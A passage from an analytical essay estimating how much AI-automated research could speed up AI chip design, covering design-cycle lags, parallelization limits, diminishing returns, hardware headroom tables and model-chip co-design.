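A tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve, though. If a design cycle takes 18 months and the chip spends three of them in the factory, speeding up the other 15 months tenfold shortens the cycle only fourfold, to 4.5 months. Teams that work on several generations at once can do better, but only for ideas that don't depend on measurements of the previous chip.

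Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading AI company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs. But adding researchers doesn't automatically speed up research, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to follow others. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for AI research in general. If research speed grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times as many researchers.

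### What happens if each gain is harder than the last

The illustration assumes that the last doubling is as easy as the first. Designers usually make the easiest improvements first, and Chan and colleagues name computer hardware as one of the fields where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research.

Suppose instead that each doubling of performance takes twice as much research as the one before. At today's speed, the first doubling takes 1.2 years, the second 2.3, the third 4.6 and the fourth 9.2. A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings, so it takes 11 years of research plus the one-year lag.

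| Headroom | Constant difficulty, today's speed | Constant difficulty, 10 times as fast | Rising difficulty, today's speed | Rising difficulty, 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.3 years | 1.2 years | 4.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 10x | 4.8 years | 1.4 years | 12 years | 2.1 years |
| 30x | 6.7 years | 1.6 years | 35 years | 4.4 years |

If design gains get harder to find, they take longer to run out, but only because they arrive more slowly. At ten times today's research speed, the first fourfold gain still takes only about 16 months, including the lag, while going from 10x to 30x takes another 2.3 years. By then, a company might do better to put its AI researchers on new transistors or memory.

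Automated research saves ten years on a tenfold gain if difficulty rises, compared with 3.5 years if difficulty is constant.

### A jump or sustained growth

The chip-technology loop accelerates only if better chips arrive in time to help with further chip research. At today's research speed, finding a tenfold design improvement takes 3.8 years in the constant-difficulty case, so the first new chips can contribute to the later work. At ten times that speed, the research would take less than five months and finish before the first new chips left the factory, so they could not help speed it up.

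Because the supply of design gains is limited, fast research produces a jump in hardware performance. Five months would also leave time for only one full-scale training test of a new number format, so researchers would have to rely on smaller trials or accept a longer schedule.

A tenfold jump would still be very valuable. The 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's top chips has been growing by about 69% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes 4.4 years. Getting it in 1.4 years would put hardware three years ahead of the trend. But if designers then had nothing left to improve, progress would slow to the rate that manufacturing supports, which Dally estimates at 9.6% a year, or a doubling every 7.6 years.

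The effect on the world's total computing capacity would be smaller at first, because old chips stay in use. That capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so new chips added 1.6 times the existing total. If the same number of new chips had each been ten times as fast, they would have added 16 times the existing total. Capacity would then have grown 17-fold, to 6.5 times the level it actually reached, assuming that memory and power supplies kept up.

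A jump in computing power could also speed up research in other fields, because more AI researchers could work on software, new memory or the next manufacturing process. Davidson and colleagues' model includes such effects between sectors. Chip design can therefore contribute to a longer acceleration even if it has little room left to improve, as long as those other fields still have much room to improve.

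### Could new kinds of models reopen the headroom?

These calculations all treat headroom as a fixed amount, but a chip is efficient only for particular workloads. When developers change how their models work, existing chips suit them less well, and designers have new inefficiencies to remove. Language models, for example, shifted demand from arithmetic toward memory and faster links between chips.

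History gives this argument some support. AI chips kept improving despite Fuchs and Wentzlaff's accelerator wall, partly because researchers learned to train and run networks using numbers with far fewer bits. This discovery was as much about models as about circuits. If AI automates both model research and chip design, such discoveries could come faster, and the same system could adapt a model and a chip to each other.

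Suppose new model designs expand the headroom for chip design gains by a factor of 1.5 a year. At today's research speed, designers improve chips by 1.82x a year, so they would take almost 12 years to use up an initial tenfold headroom, instead of 3.8 years without the expansion. At ten times the research speed, they would still use it up in about five months. After that, design gains would be limited to the 1.5x a year that new model designs make possible. Together with Dally's 9.6% a year from manufacturing, that comes to 64% a year, close to the recent growth in 16-bit speed.

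The 1.5 is invented for the example, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. Part of any renewed room for design gains also only makes up for efficiency lost in the switch to a new model. If a new model keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy 20% of the time instead of 60%, a redesign that restores the 60% makes the chip three times as fast on that model, but no more efficient than it was on the old one. Developers may still benefit, because they probably wouldn't have switched unless the new model was better in some other way.

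New models also can't raise the physical limit on operations per joule. They can reduce the number of operations a task needs or make better use of the chip, and much of the gain from needing fewer operations would also show up on old chips.

Faster model research would also make specialization riskier. If automated researchers changed the leading model design every few months, a narrowly specialized chip could be out of date by the time it shipped. Designers would then have to keep their chips more flexible, which takes more area and energy.
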